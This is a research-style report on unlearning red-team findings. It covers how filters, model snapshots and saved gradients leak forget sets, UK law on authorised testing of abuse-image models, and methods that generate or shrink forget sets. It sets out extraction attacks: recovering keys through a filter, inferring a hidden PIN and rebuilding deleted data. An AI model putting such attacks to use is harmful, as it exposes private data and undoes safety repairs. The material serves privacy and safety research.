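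In a second experiment, they put 1,000 private keys into a filter for GPT-Neo, a family of open language models. A private key is a long, secret string that lets a computer prove its identity. The models had never trained on these keys and so had nothing to unlearn. The team still recovered about 90% of the keys through the filter, using roughly 340,000 to 380,000 queries on average. The filter checked runs of 20 tokens instead of whole keys, so the team could confirm a key piece by piece. The keys leaked even though the filter stored the text only in hashed form, so hashing a list of blocked items does not prevent this kind of leak.

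Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit any single record's influence on the model, doesn't help either. The noise protects the weights, but the filter compares the output with the original data.

Filters on the input have a similar weakness. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a system that rejected any picture too similar to an earlier one, to stop people from probing an image classifier with many small variations. By uploading pictures and watching for rejections, they identified all 1,000 that other users had already sent. An attacker could use a filter built from mined jailbreaks to confirm that a prompt resembles one the red team found. This matters less than a leaked phone number, since the attacker has to write the prompt first and the filter then blocks it.

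Later work found leaks in other parts of deployed systems. The study of refusals applies much the same reasoning to unlearned models, and *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) applies it to hidden instructions. In the latter, a model was given a four-digit PIN in its instructions, told not to reveal it, and asked for lists of random numbers. The PIN slightly changed the probabilities of those numbers, so someone who had the weights and knew the format of the instructions could work out which PIN fitted best. Telling a model not to reveal a secret is therefore a poor substitute for unlearning it, at least when the weights are public.

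Broad rules leak less. For example, a chatbot that gives out only listed helplines treats Ellison's number the same as an invented one. An outsider can learn which helplines are listed, but those are public anyway. Copyrighted text is harder to protect this way because no simple rule distinguishes a novel's lines from other sentences.

### From test sets to mined sets

Most of these experiments used invented facts or text that a model had just learned in fine-tuning. A mined set usually comes from a model that saw the text only once or a few times among billions of other passages. Red-teaming nevertheless selects text that the model remembers strongly, so the update can leave more of a trace than such rare exposure would suggest. In the test by Ruzzetti and colleagues, for example, only the 161 phone numbers that GPT-J printed would go into a mined set. Since recovery from snapshots improves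 with memorisation, a mined set may be easier to reconstruct than a random sample of the training data.

The traces also don't depend on whether the text was in the training data. The embeddings change because the forget set contains certain tokens, and the likelihoods change because the update makes the model's own output less probable. A harmful reply that the model composed during red-teaming could therefore leave both traces. The prompt can also leave a trace in the embeddings, since the model processes it before predicting the reply.

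The choice of unlearning method probably matters more than the source of the data. Many developers use LoRA, which usually leaves the embedding table unchanged, so an outsider would have only the likelihoods to use. On TinyLlama, this restriction cut exact recovery by about a quarter to a half. The size of the forget set also matters. A mined set of 161 numbers is close in size to the largest forget set in the reconstruction tests, but a collection of 40,000 harmful replies is far larger, though an outsider might still recover some of them.

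Phone numbers that the model made up could give some protection. Most of the phone numbers that Gopher printed did not appear in its training text, so if a developer made the model unlearn all of them, someone who reconstructed the list would get mostly invented numbers. Checking the list against the training text first and unlearning only the real numbers would do less needless damage to the model, but then every number an outsider recovered would be real.

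Published unlearned models also carry traces of what was removed. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compared three such models with the originals. The models' developers had tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter, hazardous biology and hacking, or harmful content in general. Using the main directions in which the weights had changed, Zhong and Raghunathan could recognise between 36% and 95% of the questions about the removed material, depending on the model. This reveals the subject of the forget set but not its text. The subject is no secret when a model has unlearned bomb-making, but it would be if the model had unlearned a company's unreleased product.

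A model may also repeat the data used to correct it, even when no older snapshot is available. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, collected a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and compared them with the examples its developers had used to fine-tune it. Many samples were nearly identical to those examples. One was a mathematics problem with the same question, solution and correct answer as the original but different wrong options. Comparing spelling alone would have missed this match, and the team estimates that such comparisons understate the amount of repeated data at least tenfold.

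They did not test unlearning data, and their technique needs more control over the input than hosted chatbots normally give. But refusal training, as in Jailbreak Path Unlearning, uses mined prompts much as OLMo's training used the examples it repeated. A developer who plans to publish the weights of such a model could first sample from it and check whether the red team's prompts appear in the output, searching for similar meanings as well as exact words. The developer has to do this before deleting the prompts, because the check requires a copy of them.

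## When the law restricts making or keeping the found material

A developer in the United Kingdom can commit a crime merely by making or keeping child sexual abuse imagery, even if nobody else ever sees it. The UK Government's May 2026 factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), confirms that the ban on creating, possessing and distributing such images covers those made by AI.

Red-teaming an image model for this fault can therefore be an offence when it succeeds. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images during a test (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). In *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, describes the risk of committing an offence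 by producing such an image inadvertently.

Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that developers could neither identify when their safeguards failed nor check whether a repair had worked. The inability to check repairs matters most for unlearning. A developer might manage to train a model against abuse imagery without producing any, but retesting the model always risks producing some.

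Possessing text can be illegal too. The Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence to possess "any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually". Legislators had manuals written by offenders in mind, but a red team's log might also count as such an item if it includes a chatbot's explanation of how to groom a child. The government seems to have anticipated this, because Hanson's letter lists advice on grooming among the outputs that the government wanted testers to be able to look for.

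### A defence for authorised testers

The UK government proposed a remedy on 12 November 2025, as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. The bill became law on 29 April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against a list of offences, including those covering extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent.

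Section 111 doesn't limit who may become a tester. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says the minister could also authorise someone in a government department. A university researcher could in principle qualify, but would have no protection under this scheme without an authorisation.

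Parliament has to approve the regulations, but it doesn't vote on each tester or on the conditions the minister sets for them. The memorandum compares setting these conditions to a contractual or regulatory process. The government's reason is that the list of testers may change, and a delay could leave nobody able to examine a new tool. Sections 111 and 112 don't require anyone to publish the testers' names or conditions, so outsiders may not learn how a company has to store what it finds unless the regulations require publication.

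The regulations can let the minister change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and charge fees to recover the cost of running the scheme. They can also make it a crime to break a condition, punishable by at most a fine. The Act leaves open whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defence. Losing it would be far more serious than a fine, because the tester could again be prosecuted for the images themselves.

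The listed offences cover much more than generating a picture. The table matches some of the offences in England and Wales with steps in red-teaming and unlearning. This matching is an interpretation that no court has tested.

| Step | Listed offence that might apply |
|---|---|
| Asking a model for an intimate image of a real adult | Requesting the creation of such an image |
| Generating the image | Creating a purported intimate image of an adult, or the offences on indecent photographs of children |
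| Saving the output | Possessing prohibited images of children or extreme pornography |
| Saving a chatbot's advice on abuse | Possessing a "paedophile manual" |
| Sending the output to a colleague | Sharing an intimate photograph or film |
| Training a model to produce abuse images | Making a child sexual abuse image-generator |

Because the list includes possession and sharing, the regulations could allow testers to keep images and pass them on, but they could also allow much less.

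### What was in force in 2026

Sections 111 and 112, which came into force on 29 June 2026, let the minister create the defence through regulations, but don't themselves make testing legal. A developer can rely on the defence only after the regulations have taken effect and the minister has authorised that developer. The May 2026 factsheet describes the defence as a delegated power and gives no date for the regulations.

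In February 2026 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the bill would "ensure AI developers can directly test for and address vulnerabilities in their models" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This was a fair description of the policy's aim, but a developer deciding whether to run a test has to go by the date of its own authorisation.

### What happens to the images

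The Act contains no rule on how long testers may keep their outputs or who may see them. Any such rules would have to come from the regulations or the conditions of each authorisation. Hanson promised the Lords "strict mandatory operational safeguards", and the government announced a group of experts in AI and child safety to help design them. The group's tasks included protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks of illegal content and supporting researchers' wellbeing.

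An earlier version of the bill would have let the minister authorise tests, together with related acts "including the retention of information". The less explicit wording that replaced it covers activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with" testing. This probably includes keeping an image long enough to confirm a failure, since a tester can hardly examine an image without possessing it for a while. Keeping it for two years in case of a retest is harder to justify and would probably need express permission.

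Testers could keep less by recording only the prompt, the model version and the verdict. That would be enough for many purposes, but if the judge wrongly flagged an image, nobody could go back to it and correct the verdict.

Automatic matching can spare people from looking at some of the material. UK police maintain a database of known abuse images with millions of files, and border officers can scan a phone against it in about 15 seconds. The scanner alerts the officer to a match without showing the picture. According to the UK Government factsheet, the scanner can't detect images missing from the database. A similar scanner could recognise an abuse photograph that a model had memorised and reproduced, but most of what a test generates would be new, so a person or another program would still have to judge it.

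### Testing for a fault and collecting examples of it

The definition in section 111 covers two purposes: investigating whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and testing whether a technology can be used to create it. The definition does not mention repairing the model.

A test and a forget set need different amounts of material. A tester can stop after one illegal image if the aim is only to show that a model can produce such images, but has to continue to estimate how often it does. If a model produces an illegal image in 20% of attempts with a certain kind of prompt, a search of 3,000 attempts would create about 600 illegal images. Retesting with 3,000 attempts after a successful repair might create none, which would let the tester say with 95% confidence that the rate on such prompts is below about one in a thousand.

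A developer who used the 600 images as a forget set would have to keep them throughout the update and feed them to the model many times. It is debatable whether this is still an activity "in connection with" testing. Hanson told the Lords that the defence could help a company to "identify weaknesses and design out harmful outputs", and a test would be of little use if nobody were allowed to act on it. But the company can act on a test without training on the images, by filtering its training data, blocking certain requests or teaching the model to refuse. On a cautious reading, section 111 covers the search and the retest but not the training step between them, unless the regulations or the authorisation provide for it.

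A developer's legal risk may therefore depend on the unlearning method it chooses. Gradient ascent needs the images, while Jailbreak Path Unlearning needs only prompts and refusals. If a chatbot passes requests to an image generator, a developer could use the refusal loss from Jailbreak Path Unlearning to find weak points before any image is generated. This would not show what the image generator does when a request gets through, so the developer would still need an authorised test of the whole system.

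The developer could also avoid holding the images by having an authorised charity attack the model. The charity would run the attacks on its own computers, delete the images under its own conditions, and send back the number of failures with a description of the prompts that caused them. The developer would then repair the model and return it for a second test. This takes longer than an automated loop that searches again every few hundred training steps, but only one organisation handles the images instead of two.

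### When the unlearning tools are themselves illegal

The 2026 Act also creates an offence aimed at AI models that offenders have tuned to produce abuse images. Previously, only the images were illegal. Making, adapting, possessing or supplying such an "image-generator" will carry up to five years in prison. Offenders already trade these models. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

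The offence was not yet in force in July 2026, when the official text of *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, the section for England and Wales, was still labelled "prospective". Once in force, it could apply to a developer who uses Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU) on abuse imagery, because the method's first step is to train the harmful model that it later subtracts.

Whether this is an offence depends on what the developer made the model for. The Act refers to a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. A developer could argue that the harmful model exists only so that its weights can be subtracted, and that nobody intends to generate images with it. The factsheet supports this argument by saying that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. A prosecutor could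 answer that the developer did optimise the model to create abuse images, whatever its later use, and that a factsheet does not bind a court. Relying on the developer's argument would be reckless when other methods can do the repair.

The defence for testers might not help either. It can cover image-generators, but the factsheet's example is an organisation that possesses one to examine its capabilities. That fits a charity studying a model it found online more closely than it fits a company that built one for subtraction.

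Saved attacks on image models raise a similar difficulty. In the Scottish version of the offence, a "thing" includes information in electronic form. A saved embedding that makes a model generate erased abuse imagery again fits the wording more closely than SKU's harmful model does, because the embedding's purpose is to produce such imagery.

Another change, section 75 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, could make lists of working prompts a legal problem. It extends the offence of possessing abuse manuals to guidance on creating abuse images, though it too was still not in force in mid-2026. A bare list of prompts may not count as guidance, but an attack buffer that records which prompts worked, and how to vary the ones that failed, looks much more like it. The new Scottish offence has a defence for anyone who can prove a legitimate reason for possessing the item, which might protect a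 red team.

Anyone who has both the original model and the repaired one can use a short calculation to recover SKU's harmful model after its deletion. Keeping both files would probably be legal, since neither was made for creating abuse images, but the recovered model might be illegal.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

The scheme permits tests but doesn't require them. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the Internet Watch Foundation calls on the government to make an assessment compulsory before any AI system goes on sale. When a member of Parliament asked what effect a legal requirement would have, Narayan gave no estimate and replied that no option was off the table.

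The case for compulsory testing is that developers with large safety teams are the most likely to apply for an authorisation, pay the fees and accept the conditions, while a careless developer can choose not to apply. The need also appears to be growing. The UK Government announcement reports that the foundation dealt with 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. One report can cover a page with many images, and the total number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but the number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086.

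Requiring every company that sells an image model to red-team it would also lead many more organisations, including small ones with poor security, to create and hold illegal images. The harm from those files would still be small compared with the harm from an unrepaired public model, which offenders can use to generate as many pictures as they like. That comparison favours testing but doesn't show that each developer must do its own. A requirement to submit models to a few specialist testers would cover careless companies without leaving them with illegal images that could leak.

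## Unlearning with generated text or after the original has been deleted

An authorised charity can test a model for abuse images without passing the images to the developer. For other material, a developer may be able to avoid holding the original, or at least avoid keeping it. The developer can have a model write new text on the same subject and use that as the forget set, delete the original before unlearning, or keep only a small part of the original.

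### A textbook written from a domain name

Experts selected the research papers that make up the biology forget corpus of the WMDP benchmark. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the experts with a series of prompts to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The developer supplies only the name of a domain, such as "biosecurity".

GPT-4o-mini first lists ten subdomains. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, for a total of 800. It then writes five textbook chapters for each bullet point. A program splits the 4,000 chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest sentences as the forget set.

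The team tested this set on two models with three unlearning methods: RMU, which scrambles a model's internal signals, and RR and ELM, which train small add-ons to the weights. The table gives the scores on WMDP's biology questions. Before unlearning, Mistral 7B scored 67.5% and Llama 3 8B scored 71.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

| Model and method | Expert corpus | Generated textbook |
|---|---|---|
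| Mistral 7B, RMU | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Mistral 7B, RR | 28.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral 7B, ELM | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, RR | 29.2% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, ELM | 56.7% | 45.0% |

The textbook worked almost as well as the expert corpus on Mistral but usually less well on Llama. The expert corpus scored higher in five of the six comparisons on a combined measure of forgetting and general ability. For cybersecurity, the two produced mostly similar results, but the expert corpus severely reduced Mistral's mathematical ability when the team used RR.

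For Harry Potter, the generated textbook had a higher combined score than excerpts from the novels in all six comparisons. With RMU on Llama, the textbook lowered the score on questions about the novels from 75.6% to 26.2% and hardly changed the school mathematics score. The excerpts lowered the Harry Potter score only to 36.8%, but lowered the mathematics score from 75.3% to 20.6%. Two of the other results are hard to check because the published table repeats the excerpts' test scores in the textbook's row.

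The textbook probably works partly because its text is varied. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write chapters without the intermediate steps, the sentences became more alike and the combined score dropped for biosecurity and Harry Potter, but not for cybersecurity.

A generated biosecurity textbook is probably much less dangerous than a selection of research papers, since half of its bullet points are at school level. Zhu and colleagues released their data publicly, while SecureBio still shared the WMDP biology papers only on request. The developer doesn't need to store the textbook, because GPT-4o-mini can write a similar one from the same prompts for a retest.

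### Drawing the forget set from the model

An outside model may know different things about a subject from the model that needs the repair. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, therefore have the target model write its own forget set. Their system, BiForget, handles a broad domain in three steps:

1. The target model lists facts, characters and events that are central to the domain.
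2. It answers fixed prompts about each of them, with different amounts of randomness. A program stops this step when new answers add almost no variety.
3. It responds to 1,000 jailbreak prompts, and it writes question-and-answer pairs until the program has tested 1,000 of them for signs of memorisation.

The memorisation test, Min-K%, uses the fifth of a text's tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are fairly high, the program treats the text as memorised and keeps it. The test may not be reliable. In *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Min-K was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing training text from other text for a model trained on the emails of the energy company Enron.

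BiForget took about five hours on one graphics processor to produce a Harry Potter set half the size of the set made from the book. The table compares models after unlearning with each of these sets and with Zhu and colleagues' textbook, using negative preference optimisation with a retain term. A lower score in the first two columns means that the model reproduces less of the books or retains less knowledge of them.

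| Forget set | Word-for-word copying | Knowledge of the books | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book text | 11.0 | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| Generated textbook | 11.9 | 12.5 | 9.3 |
| BiForget | 11.4 | 12.8 | 20.8 |
| None (model retrained without the books) | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |

Unlearning with each of the three sets suppressed the books about equally, and more than retraining did. BiForget preserved the most usefulness, but the model was still more than 70% less useful than the retrained one.

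With all three unlearning methods that Xu and colleagues tried, BiForget beat the expert corpus on WMDP's biology questions but did worse on the cybersecurity questions. They attribute the worse result to the target model, Llama 3 8B, which answered only 47% of the cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning and so had less knowledge to draw on when generating text.

Some of what the jailbreaks produce isn't knowledge. In one published example, Harry Potter makes a deal with a villain who comes from the jailbreak prompt, not the novels. In another, a biosecurity expert laughs maniacally and plans to take over the world. Storing such text is harmless, but unlearning it is of doubtful use.

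For a single statement, BiForget prompts the target model to reword it, then puts the original and the new versions into the forget set. Xu and colleagues tested this on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They measured success with a statistical test in which a higher value means the edited model is harder to tell apart from one never trained on those authors. When 1% of the authors were to be forgotten, rewording raised the value from 0.08 to 0.92 for OBLIVIATE, a method from the same research group, and by between 0.02 and 0.13 for four other methods. At 10%, it raised OBLIVIATE's value by only 0.01.

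### When the forget set doesn't match the model

Someone who asks a developer to delete their personal details can't see which of those details the model has learned. The request may therefore omit facts that the model has learned, or include facts that it never did. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch forget-set misalignment.

The team created both errors on purpose. They chose 20 of TOFU's invented authors and split 15 questions about each author into three equal groups. Llama 2 7B learned the answers in two groups but never learned those in the third. The deletion request covered only one of the learned groups. The team then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent, once on the requested group alone and once with the never-learned group added. The table gives the average probability of the right answers.

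| Facts | Before | Request with learned facts only | Never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The likelihood of the facts left out of the request fell only slightly more than that of facts about unrelated authors, so most of the drop came from general damage to the model. Unlearning some facts about a person did little to remove the others. Unlearning a mined set that contains Marta Ellison's phone number but misses her home address may therefore leave the address almost as easy to extract as before.

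Adding facts that the model had never learned barely improved the forgetting, but it did much more damage to everything else. Kim and colleagues explain this with the gradients. If g_F is the gradient for the forget set and g_R is the gradient for the retain set, one step of gradient ascent with step size η changes the retain loss by approximately:

ΔL(retain) ≈ η × (g_F · g_R)

The dot product is large when both gradients are large and point the same way. Gradient ascent makes the largest updates on text that already has a low probability, so a fact the model never learned produces large updates from the first step. Since there is nothing specific to erase, these updates mostly change weights that the model uses for other answers.

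This matters for red-teaming because models can generate false information. A developer who put all the false phone numbers Gopher generated into a forget set could do the same kind of damage, although a model assigns a higher probability to a number it generates than to one somebody else invented.

### Asking the model what it knows

Kim and colleagues' remedy, CONFS, builds a forget set by questioning the target model about a person. Suppose it starts with Ellison's name.

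- The target model answers an open question about her five times. It mentions that she repairs bicycles and runs a shop.
- GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, splits the answers into single facts, such as "Marta Ellison, business, bicycle shop".
- GPT-4o picks out facts that could have further details, and the program asks the target model for them. Asked for the shop's phone number, the model gives 555-0142. If it had replied "UNKNOWN", this line of questioning would have ended.
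- GPT-4o turns every fact into one or two questions.
- The target model answers each question five more times, and the program drops facts that these answers contradict too often.

The last check is lenient. It keeps a fact if the average probability of a contradiction is below 0.7, so a fact could pass even if three of the five answers clearly contradicted it.

The team compared CONFS with the original TOFU questions and with two simpler ways to have a model write a forget set. In the first, free recall, a model writes questions and answers from memory. In the second, from the RWKU benchmark, the target model writes ordinary text about the person. The table shows probabilities after gradient ascent on the task of forgetting 10% of the authors.

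| Forget set | Facts that the model never learned | Probability of facts to forget | Probability of other authors' facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 0% | 0.303 | 0.331 |
| Free recall | 91% | 0.540 | 0.527 |
| RWKU's method | 68% | 0.385 | 0.368 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.372 | 0.621 |

Unlearning with CONFS preserved much more of what the model knew about the other authors than any rival set did, but it made the model forget a little less than the original questions did. Even after the checks, more than half of the facts in CONFS were not ones the model had learned about the authors. The authors are fictional, so the model must have invented most of these.

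Kim and colleagues keep false statements in the forget set if the model repeats them consistently, because it would also repeat them to users. This is reasonable for deciding what to suppress, but when the subject is a real person, the forget set becomes a file that mixes private facts about them with false claims, without showing which are which.

### Whether the generated text is a new copy

For a broad subject, generated text can replace the original. GPT-4o-mini's Harry Potter textbook discusses the novels without needing their text, so a developer who uses it doesn't have to store another copy of the books. BiForget's set is harder to judge because it was generated by the model that has the copying problem. If that model can recite a chapter, a prompt about the chapter might make it do so, so the developer would need to check the set for copied passages.

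Generating the text gives almost no protection to a private fact. BiForget can reword "My phone number is 555-0142" in many ways, but every useful version must contain the same seven digits. Its forget set also includes the original sentence, so ten rewordings would give a thief eleven chances to read the number instead of one.

CONFS may even make the record more sensitive than the request that started it, because it begins with a name and ends with an organised profile that includes details the person never mentioned. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it could expose sensitive information, but they argue that it reveals only what the model has already memorised. That is true of the learned facts, but an organised profile is easier to misuse than scattered answers.

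Their main experiments also send the facts to GPT-4o, which puts a copy on another company's computers. A developer can avoid this by privately running an open model with 7 or 8 billion weights. When the team used open models of that size for the same work, the forget sets were almost as accurate.

Regenerating the forget set instead of storing it helps less here than with a textbook. After a successful update, the model should no longer be able to write the forget set, so the developer would need the old snapshot to regenerate it.

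### Deleting first with RELOAD

Newatia and colleagues try to let a developer delete the original files on the day of the request. This would end dataset risk, the part of a person's risk that comes from stored files. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of getting the files and a 2% chance each year of extracting the person's data from the model. If the developer takes three months to process a request, the person faces a risk of about 0.25% from the files and 0.5% from the model in that time. Deleting the files at once removes the 0.25% risk, but the 0.5% risk remains until the model changes.

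Their method, RELOAD, relies on a simple identity. During training, the loss for a whole dataset is the sum of the losses for its examples, so the gradients add up in the same way:

∇L(forget) = ∇L(all) − ∇L(retain)

The developer saves ∇L(all) at the end of training. When a deletion request arrives, the developer deletes the person's data, calculates ∇L(retain) from the remaining data and subtracts it from ∇L(all).

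For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, which is its prediction for every data point x. The loss for each point is ½(θ − x)², so its gradient is θ − x. If the training data are 2, 4 and 9, training ends with θ at their average, 5. At that value, the three gradients are 3, 1 and −4, and the developer saves their sum, 0.

The person whose data point is 9 asks for it to be deleted. The developer deletes it and calculates the gradient for the remaining points, which is 3 + 1 = 4. The subtraction gives 0 − 4 = −4, the gradient of the deleted point. One step of gradient ascent with a step size of 0.5 changes θ to 5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, the average of 2 and 4, which is also what retraining without the 9 would give.

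The identity holds only for summed gradients. If the developer had saved average gradients, the subtraction would give 0 − 2 = −2, which is wrong. Multiplying each average by its number of data points before subtracting would correct this.

In a large model, one step can't undo everything, so RELOAD has three:

1. It takes one gradient ascent step in the direction that the subtraction gives.
2. It resets the weights that seem most closely fitted to the deleted data to fresh starting values.
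3. It trains the model on the retain set until the loss stops improving.

To choose which weights to reset, RELOAD calculates a "knowledge value" for each weight k. Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero:

KV_k = (|∇_k L(forget)| + ε) / (|∇_k L(all)| + ε)

A low value means that changing the weight would hardly improve the model's fit to the deleted data, which suggests that training has already tuned the weight to that data. Weights unrelated to the deleted data can also have low values, so RELOAD probably resets some of those too. The last step can repair much of this damage.

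The reset seems to be essential. In one test, the team made an image classifier forget the digit 8. After the gradient step alone, the classifier's top prediction for an image of an 8 was still 8. That prediction changed only after the reset.

RELOAD came close to full retraining in the main image tests. When a random tenth of the pictures was removed from CIFAR-100, a standard image collection, its accuracy on the removed pictures was within 0.3 percentage points of a retrained model's. The gap was 18.8 points for ordinary gradient ascent, which had access to the removed pictures.

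### The version for language models

RELOAD's best-known result for language models comes from a different procedure, which saves no gradients because calculating and storing them for the entire training set would take too much compute and storage. The developer asks the model about the target and collects the answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an outside model, turns each answer into a prompt designed to draw out more information about the target. The developer then takes one gradient ascent step on the new answers, resets some weights and trains the model on a small sample of the retain set.

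On Llama 2 7B, this took about eight minutes on one graphics processor. The team reports using under 0.025% of the retain set and under 7% of the weights. The first figure is puzzling because forgetting 1% of TOFU's authors leaves 3,960 questions in the retain set, and 0.025% of those is less than one question. The figure may be a misprint for 2.5%, or the team may also have counted Llama's other training text.

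In the statistical comparison, the edited model did not differ significantly from a model that had never seen the forgotten authors, and it was slightly more useful than before. When the task was to forget 5% or 10% of the authors, the model still forgot them but did not recover its usefulness. Newatia and colleagues suspect that the repair sample was too small. It had at most 195 examples, while forgetting 5% of the authors involves 200 questions.

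This version no longer avoids the forget set, because it starts with questions that identify the target, records the model's answers and sends some of that text to another company. Newatia and colleagues acknowledge that it protects privacy less well, since the prompts reveal which subject the developer is removing. If the target were Ellison's number, the collected answers would effectively be a mined set.

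### Why deletion first doesn't suit mined outputs

To use the original version of RELOAD, the developer must know which training examples to remove, and red-teaming doesn't identify them. If the developer misses a web page with Ellison's number, that page stays in the retain set.

In the one-weight model, suppose that the 9 occurs twice, so the training data are 2, 4, 9 and 9, and θ is 6. The developer finds and deletes only one 9. The gradients of the remaining points are 4, 2 and −3, which add up to 3, so the subtraction gives −3, the gradient of only one copy. The last step of RELOAD, training on the remaining data, then brings θ to 5. Without either 9, θ would be 3, but this step trains the model on the remaining copy of the material that the developer wanted to remove.

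The developer also has to plan ahead. Someone who downloads an open model has neither its training set nor its final gradients. The company that trained it could calculate the gradients, but a full pass through the training text for every batch of requests would take far more compute than an update on a few hundred mined outputs.

Some mined outputs have traceable sources. For example, a company can search its corpus for a phone number, delete every page that contains it, and then delete the attack log. RELOAD would suit this case better, if the model is small enough for the calculation. Facts that the model has combined from several pages are much harder to trace, and a harmful reply that it generated may have no particular source.

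### What the saved gradients reveal

After deleting the original, the developer still has the saved gradients, which Newatia and colleagues argue are safe enough to keep. Earlier attacks that rebuilt data from gradients needed to know how many examples the gradient covered, or assumed that no two examples had the same label, and the rebuilt pictures were usually unrecognisable. The saved gradients also combine every example in the training set, which hides each one among the others.

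This argument is strongest when the thief has only the gradients. A thief who also has the retain set and the original weights can do the same subtraction as the developer. In the first example, the result was −4 with θ at 5, so the deleted value must have been 9. If the developer had deleted both the 4 and the 9, the subtraction would have given −3. The thief could then work out that the deleted values added up to 13, but not what each one was.

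A real model has millions or billions of weights, and each one gives more information about the deleted text. Rebuilding text from them is much harder than solving for one number, but when only one record is deleted, its effect on the weights isn't mixed with the effects of other deletions.

The saved sum in the example was 0, as it always is when such a model has finished training, so a thief could have guessed it. The leak comes from having both the old weights and the retain set, so deleting the saved gradients wouldn't prevent it. Once RELOAD has finished, the developer should also delete the original weights and save new gradients for the next request. The original weights can expose forgotten material in other ways too.

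### Keeping a small part of the forget set

A developer who can't delete the whole forget set may be able to delete most of it. Zhu and colleagues' RMU runs lasted at most 100 steps, with four examples per step, so each run used no more than 400 of the textbook's 20,000 sentences. Similarly, in a test with 100 poisoned images (images altered to mislead the model), RELOAD repaired most of the damage even when the developer had identified only ten of them.

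Private details often have much less in common than poisoned images, which share a fault, or sentences about biosecurity, which share a subject. Kim and colleagues found that a model made to forget some facts about an author did not forget the rest. Chen and colleagues studied this problem with names and contact details from the Enron emails, and with the birthplaces and birth dates of the authors profiled in TOFU. They gave each unlearning method only some of the private items and tested whether the model forgot the others too.

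It often did, but not for the items a person would expect. Whether two people had emailed each other was almost unrelated to whether their details disappeared together (a correlation of −0.04). Similarity in the model's internal signals was a weak predictor (0.36). The best predictor was the dot product of the items' gradients (0.73), which measures whether the two items push the weights in the same direction. Ellison's number might therefore disappear along with a stranger's, while her own email address remained.

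Chen and colleagues used this to choose a core set, the tenth of the items whose gradients made them most useful for forgetting the rest. When they fine-tuned the edited model to try to recover the private details, they got back 32.19%, which they compare favourably with unlearning on a random half of the items. Keeping only the core set would shrink the file, but the developer still needs all the candidate items long enough to calculate their gradients. After that, the remaining dataset risk falls on the people in the core set, although the unlearning is meant to protect everyone else too.

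The recovery of almost a third of the details also shows that much of the forgetting was shallow. Chen and colleagues compared how the original and edited models represent the same text in each layer. Most of the 19 unlearning methods they tested mainly changed the last layers, where the model prepares its output, and left much of the information in the middle layers. The model then fails to answer a direct question, but a few examples in the prompt or a little fine-tuning can restore the answer.

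Constraining several layers at once reduced the recovery to 30.39%, only a slightly smaller reduction than the core set achieved. A smaller forget set therefore doesn't have to make forgetting shallower, but neither approach came close to complete removal. A developer who tests a small set should try to restore the lost details through fine-tuning, including details that were never in the set.

### What the forget set can't tell the developer

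Even a complete forget set may contain too little information for exact unlearning. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) studied methods, such as plain gradient ascent, that receive only the trained model and the examples to remove. They proved that for some kinds of model, no such method can reliably match retraining.

One of their examples is a model that marks where positive cases begin on a line and stores only the leftmost one. It stores 3 whether the positive cases are at 3, 4 and 9 or at 3, 8 and 9. If someone then asks for the 3 to be deleted, retraining would give 4 in the first case and 8 in the second. But in both cases the unlearning method receives only a model that stores 3 and a request to delete 3, so it can't be right both times. Choosing between 4 and 8 at random would be wrong half the time, and choosing 6 would always be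 wrong.

The missing information has to come either from the model, which could retain more of its training data in case of later deletions, or from data the developer keeps outside the model. RELOAD keeps a retain set and saved gradients outside the model.

Radić and colleagues also calculated how much more information a model of this kind must store. For n training points from a range of N possible values, ordinary training keeps about log₂(N/n) bits of information about the data. Supporting up to m deletions takes at least a constant multiple of m × log₂(N/n) bits, as long as m is no more than half of n. With a million possible values and 1,000 training points, ordinary training keeps about 10 bits, while supporting 100 deletions takes on the order of 1,000. The extra bits are information about the training data, which an attacker might be able to extract.

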